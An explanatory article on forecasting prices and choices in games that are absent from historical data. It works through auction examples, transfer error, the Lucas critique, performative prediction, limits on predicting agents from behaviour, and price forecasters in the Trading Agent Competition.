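# Learned forecasting in strategic environments absent from historical data

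## What makes a game new to a forecaster?

Learned forecasting in strategic environments means predicting prices, bids or choices in a game from records of earlier games. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as an auction, market or negotiation. The approach relies on the next game resembling the recorded ones, but a new participant may join, a seller may change the rules, or the players may react to the forecast. These changes affect a forecast in quite different ways, as a small auction can show.

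### A small auction

A seller offers one item to two bidders in a first-price auction, where each submits a sealed bid and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. Each bidder has a private value for the item, a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random with every number equally likely, and neither knows the other's. The winner's *payoff* is their value minus their bid, and the loser's is zero. A *strategy* is a complete rule for playing, which here turns each value into a bid.

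Suppose Ann bids half her value, and Ben, whose own value is 0.8, knows this. If Ben bids 0.4, he wins whenever Ann's value is below 0.8, which is 80% of the time. He keeps 0.4 on each win, so he earns 0.32 on average. A bid of 0.5 would almost always win but leave him only 0.3, while a bid of 0.3 would leave him 0.5 but win only 60% of the time, so either would earn him 0.30 on average. His *best response*, the choice that pays most given what the other player does, is 0.4. More generally, a bid of s at a value of v earns him 2s(v − s) on average, which is highest at s = v/2. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this argument in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions* to show that two bidders who each bid half their value are in *equilibrium*, meaning that each is best-responding to the other, so neither gains by changing alone. The proof assumes that bidders care only about their average payoff.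 A *strategy profile* lists the strategy each player is using.

One play of this auction, with its own random values and its own set of players, is a *game instance*. The *strategic environment* consists of the rules, payoffs, information and player strategies that a run of instances has in common. A thousand auctions between Ann and Ben are a thousand instances of one environment. Their next auction is a new instance, but it belongs to the same environment unless the rules, payoffs, information or strategies have changed.

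### Learned and equilibrium forecasters

Two kinds of forecaster could predict the sale price. An *equilibrium forecaster* computes it from the rules and an assumption about how people play, without using past auctions. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the winner bids half of it, so the forecast is 1/3. A *learned forecaster* fits its predictions to records of past games. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the general method, in which an analyst chooses a class of candidate rules linking observable features to outcomes, then picks the rule with the smallest average error on the data. The simplest such rule here is the average of past prices, which is also about 0.33 if Ann and Ben have been bidding half their values. *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) describes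 both kinds of forecaster in a 2002 tournament of automated travel buyers. ATTac predicted hotel prices by fitting a model to past games, while Walverine computed the prices at which supply and demand would balance.

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is *root mean squared error*, the square root of the average squared miss. Even a perfect forecaster has some error, because the values are random. This unavoidable error is the *noise floor*, and for Ann and Ben's auction it is about 0.12. In a realistic game, the noise floor can make up most of a forecaster's error. In *Forecasting Market Prices in a Supply Chain Game*, Kiekintveld, Miller and colleagues compared two predictors of customer demand in a simulated market for computers. The theoretically optimal predictor had an error of about 30, while a naive rule that carried today's demand forward had an error of about 35.

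The floor depends on what information the forecaster has. A forecaster who saw both private values before the auction would predict Ann and Ben's price exactly. Liang concludes that a method already close to the floor for its inputs can improve only with new inputs, not with a better formula.

To check that a learned forecaster has found more than the quirks of its data, researchers fit it on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its error on the rest, the test set. Cross-validation splits the data into several parts and uses each once as the test set, which makes better use of scarce records. As Liang points out, both methods estimate performance on new data *from the same distribution*.

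Predicting for a different distribution is a separate problem that requires a *held-out environment*, one that the researcher excludes entirely from training and uses only for testing. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines *transfer error* by how well a model performs on data from a new domain, such as another pool of subjects or another class of lotteries. In games, the domain is the environment. Transfer error alone can mislead because some environments are noisier than others, so it helps to calculate the *transfer penalty*, which is the transfer error minus the error that the same method makes when trained on the test environment.

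### Five ways for the next auction to be new

Suppose the archive holds 500 auctions between Ann and Ben, who bid half of what the item is worth to them, and 500 between Carl and Dora, who are keener to win and bid three quarters. The price averages 0.33 for Ann and Ben and 0.50 for Carl and Dora. The forecaster knows who is bidding and predicts that pair's average price.

The mildest novelty is a **fresh random draw**, as when Ann and Ben meet again with new values. The environment has not changed, so the forecast of 0.33 is as good as any forecast can be, and its only error is irreducible noise.

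If Ann bids against Carl, the forecaster faces a **new mix of known opponents**, because the archive covers both bidders but has no auction between them. The average price becomes 0.43, which matches neither average in the archive. A forecaster that stored only one average per pair would have no prediction for this pair. One that had worked out that Ann bids half her value and Carl three quarters of his could compute the answer. Whether the archive is adequate therefore depends on what the method extracted from it.

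Ann may not need the answer. Her best response to a rival who bids any fixed fraction of his value, from one half to all of it, is still to bid half of her own. If she mistook Carl for another Ben, she would forecast his bids a third too low but still make the best bid. *Decision value*, meaning how much better an agent does by acting on a forecast, therefore needs to be measured separately from accuracy.

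New mixes of strategies are normal in games with many players. Each game in the supply-chain tournament that Kiekintveld and colleagues studied has six players, and ten strategies can be divided among them in 5,005 ways if several players may use the same one. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman observe in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that a tournament gives results from one particular path through such combinations.

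**Opponents never seen** are harder to forecast. Suppose a new bidder, Emil, bids 0.40 every time, whatever the item is worth to him. If Ann sticks to her habit, the average price against him is 0.41, which is not unusual compared with the averages on file. But no sale closes below 0.40 when Emil bids, whereas 64% of sales between Ann and Ben did. No recombination of the four known strategies produces this, because each of them ties the bid to the value. Ann's habit is also no longer a best response (with a value of 0.7 she bids 0.35 and loses, when 0.41 would have won), so she may start to play differently.

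Research on playing games, a different task from forecasting them but one with the same structure, shows how much unfamiliar players can matter. *Melting Pot 2.0*, by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), is a test suite for populations of learning agents. The agents have unlimited access to the rules and physical setting during training, then meet players that weren't in training. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compares methods that use language models to write game strategies. Strategies from one method, ShinkaEvolve, won 78% of the time against five opponents used in training and 34% against five held-out ones. Another method scored 74% against the training opponents and had the smallest gap of all, so a large drop against unfamiliar opponents isn't inevitable.

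A familiar name also doesn't guarantee a known opponent. Tournament entrants keep updating their programs, and Kiekintveld and colleagues warn that two agents with the same name may well play differently.

A game can also be new because of **changed payoffs or rules**. Suppose the seller opens the auction to a third bidder. Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) shows that with n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of value. Three bidders therefore bid two thirds of their value rather than half, and the average price rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If they settle on that equilibrium, the old forecast of 0.33 has an error of 0.21, while the same averaging method refitted to the new auctions would have an error of 0.13, so the transfer penalty is 0.08. A change in payoffs alone can move bids just as far. If the seller keeps to two bidders but refunds half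 the winning bid, the equilibrium bid doubles to the full value.

The rules could instead change to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Course notes from the Czech Technical University show that bidding one's full value is then a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better whatever the rivals do. So Ann and Ben each double their bids. The price is now the lower of their two values, and its average is still 1/3. The old forecast's error doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, but a forecaster trained on the new auctions would also score 0.24, so the transfer penalty is zero and the increase comes entirely from noise. A forecaster of *bids* fitted to the same archive would predict bids half as large as the actual ones.

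The last possibility is **a change that the forecaster's own actions cause**. Suppose the seller in the original auction prints the price forecast in the catalogue. Ann and Ben still bid half their values, but no more than 0.02 above the printed forecast. The forecast of 0.33 was accurate before it was printed, but printing it lowers the average price to 0.29. The seller refits and prints 0.29, and the average falls to 0.27. With continued refitting, the forecast settles at about 0.23, where it matches the average price after printing.

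*Performative Prediction* (2020) named and formalized this problem, with stock prices and traffic among its examples. The resting point at 0.23 is the kind of equilibrium it describes, in which a model is optimal for the data that its own use generates. Such an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and the seller in this example would do better to print nothing. Retraining is the standard remedy for drifting data, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in this setting each refit changes the data again, and a suboptimal model is in use in the meantime.

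A forecaster can have this effect without publishing anything. An agent that buys based on its own forecast pushes the price up, and some entrants in the travel tournament allowed for this. Wellman and colleagues report that the agent sics multiplied its price estimate by 1.15 or 1.25, depending on the day, for each additional hotel room it wanted. In practice, the forecaster's influence will rarely be the only cause of change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models the data at each moment as a blend of a response to the deployed model and a shift from outside causes, with a weight between 0 and 1 setting their relative strength.

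The five cases are ordered from least to most new, and each lets a forecaster use less of the archive without adjustment than the one before. Errors don't necessarily grow in the same order. Switching to second-price rules did not make the average-price forecast less accurate, but a single well-chosen unfamiliar player could cause a large error.

### What a random split tests

Suppose a researcher shuffles the 1,000 archived auctions, fits the forecaster on 800 and tests it on the other 200. The test set then contains about 100 auctions from each pair. The training and test auctions have the same bidders, strategies and rules, and differ only in the values. The test error is near 0.15, the noise floor for the whole archive, so the researcher can fairly conclude that the forecaster handles new draws of the values.

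That figure of 0.15 would be the same whether the next auction brought Ann against Carl or Emil, a third bidder, or a printed forecast. None of these is in the archive, so no random split of it can test them. More folds or a larger archive of the same kind won't help. In a richer archive, some rare pairing might fall entirely into the test set by chance, but its few games would barely change the average. A careless split can test even less. A supply-chain game lasts 220 simulated days, and shuffling days rather than whole games puts days from the same game in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't even contain a new instance.

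A deliberate split of the same records can test the forecaster on opponents absent from its training data. If it is trained only on Ann and Ben's auctions, Carl and Dora's auctions become a held-out environment. Those same 500 auctions were familiar under the random split, so whether a game is new depends on which data the forecaster was trained on.

A game can also be new to a forecaster in one respect and familiar in every other. Emil's auction had known rules but an unknown player, whereas in the second-price auction only the rules were unknown. Researchers who build tests for game-playing agents vary players and rules separately. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) measures how agents do with new partners, and then with new partners in a new setting. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using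 Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) treat a scenario's rules and its population of other players as separate dimensions. They judged contest entries on held-out scenarios whose details the entrants did not know.

A game can also be more or less distant along a single axis. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranks language models on 50 computer-generated games, then tests the ranking on 26 games that no model had played. Ten came from the same generator, ten were card games with no betting, and six came from outside the betting-game generator. For the ten games from the same generator, the paper fixed a forecast of each model's strength before play, and the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results, where 1 would be an identical order. On the card games with no betting, the models' results had a correlation of 0.83 with their strength in the original 50. Both figures measure how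 well the models play, which may carry over to new games more easily than a price or a bid.

A deployed forecaster may lack information about how new its situation is. In the preliminary rounds of the 2002 travel tournament, according to Wellman and colleagues, the organisers drew the agents for each game at random, and entrants could not tell whom they faced. Opponents' identities became observable only in the semifinals and finals, where a fixed set of eight agents played a series of games, and only one entrant's forecaster used this information.

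## Why can behaviour in old games mislead about a new one?

Records of past games show what players did under the conditions they faced. A player who reasons the same way under new conditions may act differently, so a rule that fitted every old game can fail in a new one. An auction with more bidders is a convenient example because the correct forecast can be calculated.

### From two bidders to five

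Suppose an archive contains only two-bidder auctions, in which everyone bids half their value, and the next auction has five bidders. Values are still drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and bidders are still *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

Ann now has four rivals. If each of them bids a fraction a of their value, her bid of b beats any one of them with probability b/a and all four with probability (b/a)⁴. Her average payoff is (v − b)(b/a)⁴, which is highest at b = 0.8v as long as a is at least 0.8. So when all five bidders bid 0.8 of their value, each bid is the best response to the others. With n bidders the exponent is n − 1, which gives the (n − 1)/n formula from the previous section.

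The highest of five values averages 5/6, so the average price is 0.8 × 5/6, or 0.667. A learned forecaster that had found the "bid half" rule would predict 0.5 × 5/6, or 0.417. Its root mean squared error would be 0.27, and subtracting the noise floor of 0.11 gives a transfer penalty of 0.16.

The mistake would also cost a bidder money. If Ann kept bidding half her value while her four rivals bid 0.8 of theirs, she would earn only 38% of the most she could.

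Adding three-bidder auctions to the archive would show that bids rise with competition, but not how fast. The fraction of an item's value that bidders offer goes from 0.5 with two bidders to 0.667 with three. A straight line through those points reaches 1.0 at five bidders, which would leave them no profit, and at six they would bid more than the item is worth to them. Adding four-bidder auctions, where the fraction is 0.75, would only partly solve the problem. A straight line fitted to all three points gives 0.89 at five bidders, while a quadratic curve through them gives 0.75 and then turns downwards.

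The quadratic and (n − 1)/n both fit the three points exactly, so accuracy on the archive can't distinguish them. The difference is that the equilibrium forecaster, unlike the curve-fitter, has an explanation of why bids rise.

### When real bidders depart from equilibrium

That advantage depends on people bidding as the theory assumes. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer tested this assumption in *Varying the number of bidders in the first-price sealed-bid auction* (2013). Each of 110 students bid in 50 auctions, and the number of bidders stayed the same for each student. The students saw no one else's bids and did not learn their earnings until the end. The table gives the average bid as a fraction of value, first for all values and then for the top quarter.

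| Bidders | Equilibrium | Observed, all values | Observed, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.860 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.870 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.842 | 0.889 |

Bids rose with the number of bidders, but more slowly than in equilibrium. They were above the equilibrium level with three bidders, close to it with five and below it with seven or more. For the average bid with fourteen bidders, reusing the five-bidder figure of 0.809 would give an error of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the equilibrium forecast. For the top quarter of values, the errors would be 0.08 for reusing the five-bidder figure and 0.04 for the equilibrium forecast. Bidders with high values usually win, so the equilibrium forecast may still be better for predicting prices, even though it is worse for predicting average bids. The groups were small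 (12 to 28 students for each number of bidders), so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Adjusting a theory to fit one environment can make it less accurate in another. Risk aversion is a common explanation for high bids in laboratory auctions, since a cautious bidder will give up some profit for a better chance of winning. In a standard version of that theory, the degree of risk aversion that reproduces 0.755 with three bidders implies 0.95 with fourteen. The observed figure with fourteen was 0.842, so the adjusted forecast is further off than the risk-neutral one.

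Equilibrium forecasts can also miss the effect of a rule that the theory treats as irrelevant. Revealing the winning bid after each auction does not change the risk-neutral equilibrium. But when Füllbrunn and Neugebauer revealed it, students with high values bid above the equilibrium level, as in most earlier experiments.

### The Lucas critique

The fraction 0.5 in the two-bidder archive depends partly on the number of rivals, although it looks like a trait of the bidders alone. Macroeconomists had the same problem with the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Lucas described it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

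The models he criticised have the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t).

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, x_t stands for policy and other outside influences, and ε_t is a random shock. The parameters θ are fixed numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an analyst puts a different path of x into the equation for each. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

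Lucas argues that the parameters θ won't stay fixed when policy changes. They summarise the decisions of households and firms, whose best decisions depend on the policy they expect. A change in policy changes their expectations, and therefore their decisions and θ. He therefore replaces the fixed θ with a function θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that policy follows. In the auction, λ is the number of bidders, n, and θ(λ) is (n − 1)/n. Data from a single policy regime are enough to estimate only one point on that function.

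One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for buying equipment. A firm will buy sooner if it expects the credit to lapse than if it expects it to last. Using typical values for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculates that a frequent but brief credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5, though he expects that realistic delays in investment would reduce it. In both cases, an estimate that treated the credit as permanent would be far too low.

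His best-known example concerns the relation between inflation and output. In his model, sellers produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. As long as average inflation is steady, this happens in years of high inflation, so the data show output rising with inflation. A government that raises average inflation to exploit this pattern doesn't raise output for long, because sellers come to expect the higher rate.

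The error isn't always large. Lucas also considers households that base their spending on an estimate of their long-run income. If the government adds random supplements to their income that average zero, an equation fitted to the old data still predicts average spending correctly and gets only the variability wrong. The critique shows that the relation changes with policy, but the size of the change has to be worked out case by case.

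Lucas largely exempts short-term forecasting from his criticism. He accepts that forecasters of the time made good forecasts, because they kept refitting their equations and so could follow slow changes in the parameters θ. He objects to treating that success as evidence that the same models can compare policies. Even short-term forecasts can go wrong, for example when an openly temporary tax immediately changes how much of their income people spend.

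He also thinks some changes are easier to forecast than others. When everyone understands a new rule, an analyst can try to work out the best response to it. When policy shifts through a series of unannounced decisions, people learn about it gradually and unsystematically, and he considers their response unpredictable. Likewise, in the auction, 0.8 is a reasonable forecast if the seller announces that there are five bidders. But if Ann has to discover the extra competition by losing, her bids in the meantime depend on how she learns.

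### Changed inputs and changed relations

A game can be unfamiliar without changing how behaviour depends on conditions. Suppose Ann and Ben both happen to value the next item at 0.9, and the archive contains no auction with two values that high. The inputs are new, but the bidders still bid half their value, so the forecast of 0.45 is correct.

Now suppose the seller switches to better items, so values always fall between 0.5 and 1, and both bidders know this. Ann can no longer hope that Ben's value is very low. The equilibrium bid is now halfway between 0.5 and the bidder's value, so with a value of 0.9 she bids 0.7. The average price is 0.667, but the "bid half" rule predicts 0.417. Both figures are the same as in the five-bidder auction.

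Ann's value is 0.9 in both cases, but in one the high values are a coincidence and in the other they reflect a lasting change that the bidders understand. Outside strategic settings, a forecaster can often handle new inputs by giving more weight to similar past cases. In a game, a lasting change in the inputs tends to change the relation between inputs and behaviour too, because players consider what their rivals are likely to have. Reweighting the old auctions could not produce a bid of 0.7 at a value of 0.9, because nobody in the archive made that bid at that value.

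### More than one equilibrium

Even when the rules are known, assuming perfectly rational players may not determine a forecast, because many games have several equilibria. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer note that the first-price auction has only one equilibrium when bidders are risk-neutral, which avoids this problem.

Suppose a seller offers two identical items in separate auctions at the same time, and Ann and Ben can each enter only one. Each values an item at 1. If they enter different auctions, each wins at a price of zero. If they enter the same one, they bid the price up to 1 and neither makes a profit. Ann entering the first auction and Ben the second is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each tosses a coin to choose an auction, and they end up in the same one half the time.

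A forecaster can't determine from the rules which of these will occur. It can use past games to predict this as long as the environment stays the same. If Ann has always entered the first auction, she probably will again. But if a stranger takes Ben's place or the seller adds a third auction, the old pattern may not carry over, and the players could settle on any equilibrium of the new game. An equilibrium forecaster then needs an extra assumption about which equilibrium the players choose, and a learned forecaster has to rely on the old convention continuing.

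A public forecast could determine who enters which auction. If a newspaper predicts that Ann will enter the first auction and Ben the second, both have a reason to do so. If it had predicted the opposite, that would have come true instead.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that influences what it predicts is *performative*, like the catalogue price in the previous section. *Performative Prediction* formalises this idea. Let θ be the parameters of a forecasting model and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on an observation Z. The distribution changes with θ, unlike in ordinary forecasting, where it is fixed.

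The catalogue forecast settled at 0.23 because it was then the best forecast for the data it generated. A model θ* with this property is called *performatively stable*:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

A *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest average loss once its effect on the data is counted, so θ varies in both places:

θ_opt = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

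A stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest error, as *Performative Prediction* shows with a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.75 is stable because it makes the true chance exactly 0.75. A forecast of 0.83 overstates the true chance, which becomes 0.77, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in a 2023 overview also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe this as the difference between learning and steering.

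Repeated retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. *Performative Prediction* proves that it converges to a unique one when the loss function is well-behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single price forecast scored by squared error, retraining converges if any change in the forecast moves the average price by less than some fixed fraction, below one, of that change. The paper also gives an example with no stable point, where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. With retraining, the forecast then alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time. Something similar could happen if a forecast of high prices kept all the bidders away and a forecast of low prices attracted many.

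*Online* methods adjust a model slightly after each observation instead of refitting it from scratch. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that these methods converge to performative stability if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the alternating example, no single forecast is stable, so only a mixture of forecasts could be.

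The catalogue forecast was stable but bad for the seller. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which methods that look for stable models converge to the worst one available when each model is judged on the data it generates. However, *Performative Prediction* proves that stable and optimal models lie close together when the forecast's influence is weak and the loss function meets certain conditions, so the danger is greatest for influential forecasts.

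A good track record doesn't rule out this danger. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, whenever it predicts a given value, outcomes average that value. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters are performatively stable if they meet a strict form of calibration that also covers many subgroups. Such a forecaster would have an excellent record even if its forecasts had steered the market to a poor outcome.

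TacTex, the program that won the 2006 supply-chain tournament, keeps its forecasts private but plans its sales around the changes it predicts in computer prices. Pardoe and Stone (2007), in *Adapting Price Predictions in TAC SCM*, point out that this behaviour may shift prices and make the predictions wrong. They think the agent, rather than the learning method, should account for this. They did include TacTex in every simulated game, always with the same predictors, so the recorded prices already reflected its influence with those predictors, but not the influence it would have with a new one.

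### What past behaviour can rule out

These failures leave open the more general question of how much an observer could ever infer from an agent's past choices about its behaviour in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) answers it under generous assumptions. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets the conditions.

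They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect, and that it chooses the decision with the highest average utility under this model. The agent is also *grounded*, which means its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. Only the agent's model is hidden from the observer, who sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, and has enough data to know all the relevant probabilities.

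The main example is a system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A new group of patients also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that level naturally, and among them B always worked while A worked half the time. The other 60% had a different level, so nobody has seen how they would respond at the new one.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match the original data perfectly. In the first, B would work for 80% of the new group and A for 20%. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An agent with the first model chooses B and an agent with the second chooses A, although their past behaviour was identical.

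The 40% contribute 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to B's advantage over A. The other 60% could add or subtract up to 0.6, so the advantage lies somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't tell which treatment is better.

The observer can rule out a choice when the unseen cases are too few to reverse the observed advantage. In the simplest version of the theorem, let p be the share of past cases that matched the new conditions, and g the advantage of one choice over another in those cases. The observer can rule out the worse choice exactly when pg is greater than 1 − p. If g is 0.5, as in the medical example, more than two thirds of past patients must have had the new blood pressure level. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one remains.

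Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range of what it might do in a new one. Suppose a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, and that 64% of past patients already met both conditions. If one treatment was better by 0.4 among them, its observed contribution is 0.26. This is less than the unseen share of 0.36, so the observer can't rule out the other treatment. Suppose the agent has also worked in a clinic that fixed everyone's diet, and learned the effects of its decisions there. If 80% of that clinic's patients met both conditions, the same advantage contributes 0.32. This exceeds the unseen share of 0.20, so the observer can now rule out the other treatment. The second clinic helps because it already had part of the coming change. More patients from the original clinic would not have helped, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data from it.

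Bellot and colleagues prove that when an agent knows certain conditions have changed but nobody has specified how, no amount of behavioural data can rule out any decision it might make. A player facing a new opponent with an unknown strategy is in much the same position. If Ann knows only that Emil bids differently from Ben, her next bid depends on how she imagines Emil bids, and a forecaster can't learn that from her auctions against Ben.

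Information about the new environment can help even if it doesn't include outcomes. In another version of the medical example, the observer and the agent both know that 90% of the new patients have the blood pressure level that 40% had before. The calculated range for B's advantage is then −0.55 to 1, which still rules out neither treatment. This method can miss cases in which the agent is predictable, so failing its test doesn't prove that prediction is impossible.

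Real agents won't meet the assumptions exactly. When Bellot and colleagues let the agent's beliefs differ slightly from the true probabilities, the original range of −0.4 to 0.8 widens to −0.55 to 0.88. If the agent pursues a goal that only usually agrees with the one the observer measures, the range in their example is −0.64 to 0.82. An agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the observer can predict its choice only when one option is better by a clear margin. Knowing more about the causal structure can narrow the range, for example if the observer knows that a measured variable accounts for the link between blood pressure and the outcome.

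All of these results describe the worst case. A decision counts as possible if any consistent model favours it, however unlikely that model is, and the theorems assign no probabilities to the models. A range of −0.4 to 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the agent will choose A a third of the time, or even that it is at all likely to. The range also doesn't measure a forecaster's typical error. Many real agents may have models that carry over to new conditions in ordinary ways, and a forecast of an average price can be close even when individual choices are uncertain.

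A forecaster can also do better than these limits by making assumptions that the behaviour alone doesn't justify. The equilibrium forecaster does this when it applies (n − 1)/n to five bidders, and a learned forecaster does it whenever it extends a curve beyond its data. Success in a few new games would show that the assumptions suited those games, but under the theorems they could still fail in the next one.

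## How well do market forecasts hold up against new opponents?

Researchers have to test forecasters on opponents missing from the training data to learn how large their errors usually are, because worst-case theorems don't measure typical error. They have done this many times in the Trading Agent Competition, an annual tournament that began around 2000. Research teams enter programs, called agents, that trade with each other in a simulated market, and the opponents change from round to round and year to year. The two best-studied games are a travel market and a supply-chain market. In both, an agent has to make commitments before it knows the prices it will face.

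### Hotel prices in the travel game

In each travel game, eight agents each arrange trips for eight clients. A trip needs a flight in, a flight out and a hotel room for every night of the stay. Two hotels, the better Tampa Towers and the cheaper Shoreline Shanties, each have 16 rooms a night for four nights. Each hotel has a separate auction for each night, in which the 16 highest offers win and all pay the lowest winning offer.

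Flight prices tend to rise, so agents do well to buy flights early, which fixes their clients' travel days. But the hotel auctions close one at a time, in random order, from the fourth minute of the game, and agents rarely bid seriously before then. In the 2002 final, four of the eight agents had on average bought flights for all their clients within 45 seconds, so they chose travel days before the game had produced any information about hotel prices.

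Wellman and colleagues surveyed the 2002 entrants, and 13 reported explicitly forecasting hotel prices. Ten of those used averages of past prices. One of the ten, harami, averaged prices from the previous 200 games, while cuhk used only the last ten games. SouthamptonTAC sorted past games into three levels of competition, each with its own price list, and switched lists when recent games suggested that the level had changed.

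Two entrants used machine learning. ATTac's forecaster used boosting, which adds up many simple rules, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before. Its inputs were the opening flight prices, the identities of the other agents and the order in which the hotel auctions closed. Since nobody knew that order in advance, ATTac averaged over the possible orders. Stone, Schapire and colleagues describe how the agent calculated its bids from the learned model of prices in *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*. The other entrant, kavayaH, had a separate neural network for each hotel and night, with inputs that recorded whether flights on one day cost much more than flights on the next.

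Walverine, which Wellman and colleagues built themselves, used no past games. It looked for a set of hotel prices at which clients would want exactly the 16 rooms available at each hotel each night. Starting from a guess, it repeatedly adjusted each price by the rule

p_{t+1} = p_t + α_t (x(p_t) − 16),

where p_t is the price at step t, x(p_t) is the number of rooms that clients would want at current prices, and α_t sets the size of the adjustment. If clients want more than 16 rooms the price goes up, and if they want fewer it goes down. To calculate demand, Walverine combined the known preferences of its own eight clients with the expected preferences of the other 56, which it could work out because the rules of the game specify how clients are generated.

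This is a simpler kind of equilibrium forecast than the one for Ann and Ben's auction. It assumes that every agent treats prices as given and picks the best trips at those prices. Real entrants could affect prices, since each accounted for an eighth of the demand, and not all of their programs chose trips this way.

### Measuring the value of a forecast

Wellman and colleagues compared the forecasts on two measures. The first was Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors across the eight hotel prices. The second was the *expected value of perfect prediction* (EVPP), which measures how much an agent loses by choosing trips using its forecast instead of the true prices.

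Suppose a client likes two trips equally and the flights cost the same. The agent forecasts a hotel bill of 100 for the first trip and 150 for the second, so it books the first. If the bills turn out to be 180 and 120, a perfect forecast would have saved 60. If they turn out to be 140 and 150, the forecast for the first trip was wrong by 40, but a perfect forecast would have saved nothing because the first trip was still cheaper.

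More formally, let s(r, p) be the surplus from trip r at prices p, meaning its value to the client minus the cost of flights and rooms. Let r*(p) be the trip with the largest surplus at those prices. If the agent forecasts p̂ and the true prices are p, the value of perfect prediction for that client is

VPP(p̂, p) = s(r*(p), p) − s(r*(p̂), p).

EVPP is the average of this quantity over all the clients the game could generate. Lower is better, and zero means the forecast would lead every client to the best trip.

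EVPP is in the same units as game scores and each agent has eight clients, so lowering EVPP by 1 should raise an agent's score by about 8. Wellman and colleagues checked this in three series of games between versions of Walverine and found gains of 8.9 to 11.6 points. They think the gains exceeded 8 because EVPP only counts the first choice of trip, while forecasts also help with later bids. However, they point out that these games differed from the tournament because all the agents chose trips in much the same way. In the tournament, more accurate agents also scored higher, but accuracy explained little of the variation in scores.

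### Averages, learned forecasts and equilibrium

The comparison covered twelve agents, with two versions of ATTac, over the 60 games of the 2002 semifinals and final. As a benchmark, Wellman and colleagues also searched for the fixed list of eight prices that would have done best over those games. Nobody could have known this list in advance, but its score is the best that any unchanging average could have achieved.

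On EVPP, only Walverine and the 2001 version of ATTac beat the fixed-list benchmark. The two did not differ by a statistically significant amount on either measure, so a method with no historical data did as well as the best learned one. The other learner, kavayaH, was among the most accurate by distance but did not beat the benchmark on EVPP. Its figures are less certain because it supplied forecasts for only 45 of the games.

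The averages did poorly partly because prices varied so much from game to game. Six agents each used the same forecast in every game, and for the first night at Shoreline Shanties they predicted prices between 19 and 30. The actual price had a median of 9 but averaged 68, because it was very high in a few games. No single forecast could have been close both in those games and in the rest.

The three most accurate forecasters (Walverine, kavayaH and the 2001 version of ATTac) were the only ones that used flight prices. Cheap flights on a particular day encourage clients to travel then, which raises hotel prices on the following nights. Wellman and colleagues removed this information from Walverine by setting every opening flight price to the average of 325, and its EVPP rose from 38.0 to 47.9. Removing Walverine's knowledge of its own clients instead raised EVPP only to 38.6.

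Ignoring flight prices increased EVPP by 9.9, which corresponds to about 80 points a game at 8 points per unit. That is substantial in a final where the agents' average scores ranged from 3,069 to 3,413.

Flight prices, however, are drawn at random at the start of each game and don't depend on who is playing. Using them helps a forecaster adjust to a new random draw, the mildest of the five kinds of novelty. Every semifinalist had played 440 games in the preliminary seeding round before these 60 games. Agents that averaged data from the seeding games therefore faced mostly new mixes of known opponents in the semifinals and final, although some teams may have changed their programs after seeding.

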